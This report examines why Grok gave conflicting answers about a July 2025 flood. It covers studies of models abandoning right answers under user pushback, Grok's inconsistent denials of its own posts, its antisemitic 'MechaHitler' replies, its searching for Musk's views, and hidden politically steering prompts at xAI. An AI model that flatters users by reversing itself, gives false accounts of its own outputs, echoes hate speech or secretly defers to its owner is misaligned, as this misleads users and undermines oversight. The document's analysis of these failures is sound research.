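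On 240 short moral dilemmas, the results depended heavily on the kind of pushback. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reversed itself 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 13 points for the stated opinion and 22 for the mild dispute. Both kinds of pushback had far more effect where a model was already unsure. The effect was 37 to 40 points larger on dilemmas where the model's repeated answers had differed than on those where they had all agreed. If Grok was unsure about the flood, as its conflicting replies suggest, a user's objection could easily have changed its answer.

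A reversal may also be an improvement. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The effect of the challenge depended on how much the model could write before its final answer. The table gives the results for one of the models, Qwen3-4B, on a general knowledge test. A token is a word or part of a word.

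| Limit on the reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

Lee derives a simple rule from such figures. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

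so pushback helps only when a is below c ÷ (c + k). For Qwen3-4B that threshold is 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones. Its accuracy before the challenge was 66%, which is why the same objection did slight harm in one case and good in the other.

According to Czopek, Grok's posts on X are often shorter than 450 characters, or roughly 100 tokens. They resemble the short replies in Lee's experiment, which improved little when challenged. The comparison fails if Grok did longer hidden reasoning before posting. The rates at which models change their answers also differ widely between experiments. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Neither experiment's figures can be applied to Grok, but both suggest that a one-word retreat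 under questioning is ordinary.

### Why Grok's explanations are not evidence

Users often asked Grok itself what had happened. Grok explains an old post the way it produces any other reply, by generating a plausible answer to the question. It has no record of the post unless the thread or a search supplies it. Grok may therefore have had nothing to check the disputed screenshot against when it wrote "I never posted it".

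Grok contradicted itself more clearly about a reply on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which it first called fake and later called a "glitch". If the reply was fake, Grok never posted it, so it could not have been a glitch. Grok's accounts of its Hitler posts conflict too. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok described the name "MechaHitler" as "pure satire", while Czopek quotes it as calling the posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration".

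Grok's statements about itself are sometimes right. In February 2025, its replies to users described an instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism. The claim became credible because an xAI engineer confirmed it. A denial or admission from Grok about the flood replies would need similar support, such as a link to the post or a record from xAI.

### How to tell the causes apart

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask Grok the same question many times, in several wordings, with and without pushback. Each question would need a new thread so that Grok's earlier answers did not affect the new ones. With 200 replies to each version, a "yes" share of around 60% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

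| Cause | What to vary | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing: repeat one question within a few minutes | Both "yes" and "no" appear |
| Wording | "In part because Trump gutted", "led to", and a neutral version | The share of "yes" changes with the phrasing |
| News | The articles and posts Grok can retrieve | The share changes when a new source appears |
| Pushback | An objection from the right, one from the left, or none | Answers move towards whoever objects, by more than in the control |

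The control matters because Grok sometimes changes its answer when a user just asks again. The wordings should also include a reversed question, to which "no" would mean that the cuts contributed. Huang and Zhang found that pressure pushes yes-or-no answers towards "no" whatever the "no" stands for, and a tester could mistake that tendency for a change in Grok's position. To measure the effect of news, testers could adapt a method used by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact. Since February 2026, it has put neutral questions to Grok, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini just before publishing its articles, to get a baseline for checking whether a fact-check changes the answers.

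Running the test today would not show how Grok answered that weekend, because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. Even an old copy of Grok 3 would not be enough without the same search results and system prompt. If somebody had run the test throughout the weekend, it could also have helped to detect tampering. A sudden change in the share of "yes" answers, while the question and available sources stayed the same, would have pointed to a change at xAI.

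## Whether xAI changed the answers for political reasons

Chance and wording can explain Grok's contradictory replies about the flood, but they don't rule out that xAI deliberately changed Grok's answers on a political matter. People at the company had made such changes twice earlier that year.

### What people accused xAI of

No named, dated accusation has surfaced that xAI altered the flood replies. Most people who complained about the replies thought Grok was wrong or left-wing. On 6 July an X user called Mila Joy wrote that she had stopped using Grok because "It isn't accurate", and MobileSyrup (2025) connects her post to the flood answers. Some of Musk's supporters also objected, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. PJ Media blamed a loaded question and bad sources, and Fast Company took the answers as a sign that Musk's update had not yet rid Grok of its "wokeness".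 The Daily Beast came closest to a charge of tampering, but it only wondered whether the next version would "muzzle" Grok.

The charge that Musk was pushing Grok to the right was about its answers in general. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described complaints from users on 8 July. In the main example, Grok cited the conservative Heritage Foundation to argue against electing more Democrats and praised "needed reforms like Project 2025". The article does not mention the flood.

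MobileSyrup hinted at the opposite motive. Musk was feuding with Trump over the president's budget, so an answer that blamed Trump's cuts for the deaths "certainly helps" Musk. But Grok also blamed Musk's DOGE, which weakens this theory.

Grok's replies alone can't prove tampering, because a political motive would explain either answer, whether it was a wish to protect Trump and Musk with the "No" or to hurt Trump with the "Yes". Proof would require evidence of a change made at xAI at the right time.

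### Why the suspicion was reasonable

Questions about political meddling with Grok began soon after its launch in 2023, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. It revealed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Czopek reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, noted that the explanation raised new questions about the company.

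Removing the instruction may not have ended its effect. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article suggests that xAI may have been using other controls, such as further training. When someone called for xAI to disclose such controls, Babuschkin answered, "Good point". New search results could also have changed the answers.

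In the second case, on 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had helped to spread, in replies to questions about baseball, pets and cartoons. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In the statement quoted by VentureBeat, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could review every change, and to introduce stricter internal review and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

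In both cases xAI blamed an individual. Whether or not that was true, the incidents showed that one person could change Grok's political answers for everyone on X. Both were discovered within days, because Grok recited the February instruction and brought up the subject of the May one far too often. Nobody has found a similar instruction about DOGE or the weather service.

Musk gave users another reason for suspicion by saying openly that he wanted different answers. In early June a user told him that "leftist indoctrination" had manipulated Grok, and he replied, "I know. Working on fixing that this week", according to *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News story. That month Grok also told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively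 false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", though several studies support what Grok had said about deaths. He then asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. In one of the replies that Czopek lists, a user claimed that second-hand smoke does not exist.

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should "notice a difference", but he didn't explain what had improved. A reader who had followed all this and then saw Grok give two conflicting answers about Musk's cost-cutting had good reason to suspect xAI of changing the answers for political reasons.

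### Which changes came early enough

The announcement came before the flood replies, but the best-known change to Grok's published prompt came too late to explain Saturday's contradiction. At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added lines telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI education non-profit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change came on Monday, and eWeek reports several updates between Sunday and Tuesday.

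The table gives the main events in Eastern time.

| Time | Event | What xAI disclosed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 July, 5:23 a.m. | Musk announces an improved Grok | No details of the change |
| Saturday 5 July | Grok gives both "Yes" and "No" on the flood | |
| Sunday 6 July, 12:42 a.m. | Earliest dated Grok reply about Jewish executives in Hollywood | |
| Sunday 6 July, 7:01 p.m. | New lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims | The full wording, on GitHub |
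| Tuesday 8 July, about 2 a.m. | Outdated instructions go live on X | Nothing until 11 July |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 6 p.m. | xAI disables Grok's replies | |

Hansen also described an earlier prompt update, from about two months before, in which xAI had warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media. If xAI published everything it used, that older prompt was in force all Saturday, for both the "Yes" and the "No", so it cannot explain why the two answers differed.

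But xAI did not publish everything it used. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks xAI's prompts on his blog, points out that the company updated its GitHub page by hand. So the new lines, which xAI published at 7:01 p.m., could have gone live on X earlier. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* also allows for changes that xAI never made public.

Grok may already have changed by Saturday night. Before the update, it had linked claims of "Jewish control" of Hollywood to antisemitic myths. The first dated reply criticising Jewish executives came 18 hours before xAI published the new prompt lines. The cause might have been Musk's "improvement", an early release of the new prompt, or the user's leading question about "a particular group". Other replies from the same days do not fit a successful push to the right. Under Musk's announcement, Grok wrote that gender identity had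 "potentially infinite variations", and a disappointed user replied that it was "not fixed".

The flood replies also fit poorly with a secret change to protect Musk or Trump. Such a change makes sense only if the replies came in the order Business Insider gives, with the "No" second. Even then, the change would have been incomplete, because Grok still presented the inflated funding cut as fact in the reply where it disowned a screenshot.

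That reply was probably posted late Saturday, but it may have been posted Sunday evening, when the new lines were public. A post ID beginning with 1941996 or a higher number would show that it came after the new lines.

### What the New York Times test showed

In September 2025 the New York Times published the best evidence of how far xAI could move Grok's answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the API that software developers use. They repeated the questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This let them see how a new prompt changed the answers, without the differences in threads and users that complicate comparisons on X.

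By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData. xAI could clearly shift Grok's politics with a few sentences, but not precisely.

The effect was large enough to change Grok's answer on which political side had been more violent. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to choose, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The shifts were also easy to undo. Answers moved sharply left just after xAI dealt with the Hitler posts, then back within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. On 11 July xAI told Grok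 not to "blindly trust" mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

The Times also tested a version sold to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The slant on X therefore came largely from choices xAI made in its prompts.

None of this shows that xAI steered the flood answers. The test's questions came from a standard survey of political views, and the first tested prompt with the "politically incorrect" line dates from the day after Grok answered "Yes" and "No". The test also could not fully recreate Grok as it ran on X, with its live threads and any instructions that xAI kept private. For example, Grok refused to answer the violence question in the test under the May prompt, but in June, apparently under the same prompt, it told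 a user on X that right-wing violence was more frequent and deadly.

In another case, Grok's answer changed as Musk had promised. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's favourite causes, according to WUSF's (2025) introduction to an interview about the Times's findings. In the flood case, Musk is not known to have complained about the answer or promised to change it, and the answer may have changed in the opposite direction.

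### How the flood led to the Hitler posts

The MechaHitler episode began with an argument about the flood's victims. An account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, called the children who had died at the camp "future fascists". Grok attacked the account, singled out the surname as Jewish and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. It also claimed that a woman in a screenshot was the account's owner. NPR traced what seemed to be the video in the screenshot to a 2021 TikTok post and found no sign that the woman was connected to the account, according to Michigan Public. Far-right users noticed Grok's remarks and urged it on, and in one of their threads it named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate".

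Many people, including Willison at first, blamed the lines that xAI had published on Sunday. NPR reported that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday. xAI gave a different explanation late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said that an update to the code behind the X chatbot had brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, and that these stayed active for 16 hours, until it disabled Grok. The shutdown would therefore have been at about 3 p.m. Pacific on Tuesday, which is consistent with reports that Grok stopped giving text answers that afternoon.

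xAI's engineers looked for the cause by experimenting with the instructions, including removing parts of them to see what difference it made. They blamed three passages:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

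According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, to keep users engaged. Grok was likely to respond to a thread full of antisemitic jokes with another one. The passage about political correctness resembles Sunday's line, but the wording xAI blamed was different and reached Grok by another route about 31 hours later.

xAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Grok's remarks about Jewish executives came two days before the old instructions returned, so those instructions can't have caused them. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, objected more broadly that a small prompt change does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. If he was right, xAI had also been careless about safety when it built the model. xAI has an interest in blaming a coding error rather than its training or Musk's wish for a less "woke" chatbot,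 and no outsider has repeated its experiments.

According to xAI, the old instructions were not active on 5 July, so they can't explain the "Yes" or the "No" in the flood replies. But Willison found that the passage about political correctness had never appeared in xAI's published prompts, although the company had promised in May to let the public review every change. Grok could have been following other unpublished instructions on 5 July, and the GitHub record would not show them.

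### How xAI has handled political answers since

Grok can also side with its owner without being told to. Days after the flood, users of the new Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, it looked up what Musk had written about Israel and Gaza. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok's published prompt did not tell it to do this. Willison's explanation was that Grok could identify who had built it and inferred whose opinion counted. xAI acknowledged the problem and told Grok to rely on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. If the older Grok 3 had the same habit, it did not prevent an answer unfavorable to Musk on 5 July.

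Another instruction is relevant to questions like Claude Taylor's. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological steering, reproduces the Grok 4 prompt, under which the model "may ignore those user-imposed restrictions" when a user tries to force a format or a partisan response on a subjective political question. Grok could therefore have refused to answer "yes or no" about the weather service and explained what was still unknown. This instruction also steers political answers, but xAI disclosed it, and it does not favour either party.

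By October 2026 Grok was leaning heavily towards Republicans in at least one kind of test. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races, requiring a single name. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok picked the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. The researchers used the API. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps refused to choose until Parikh found ways around the refusals, and that their picks then largely matched those from the API.

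Much of Grok's preference seems to have come from the sources it found online. Its searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). A company could therefore tilt a chatbot's answers through its choice of search tools and sources, without mentioning politics in the prompt. GPT's record was equally lopsided, which is a reason not to treat a strong lean as proof that somebody intended it.

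The researchers also found extra instructions that the user could not see in some requests to Grok. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, did not comment in time for the first report of the study. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that Grok's published prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects that September. The published prompts are therefore unlikely to include the one for Grok 4.7.
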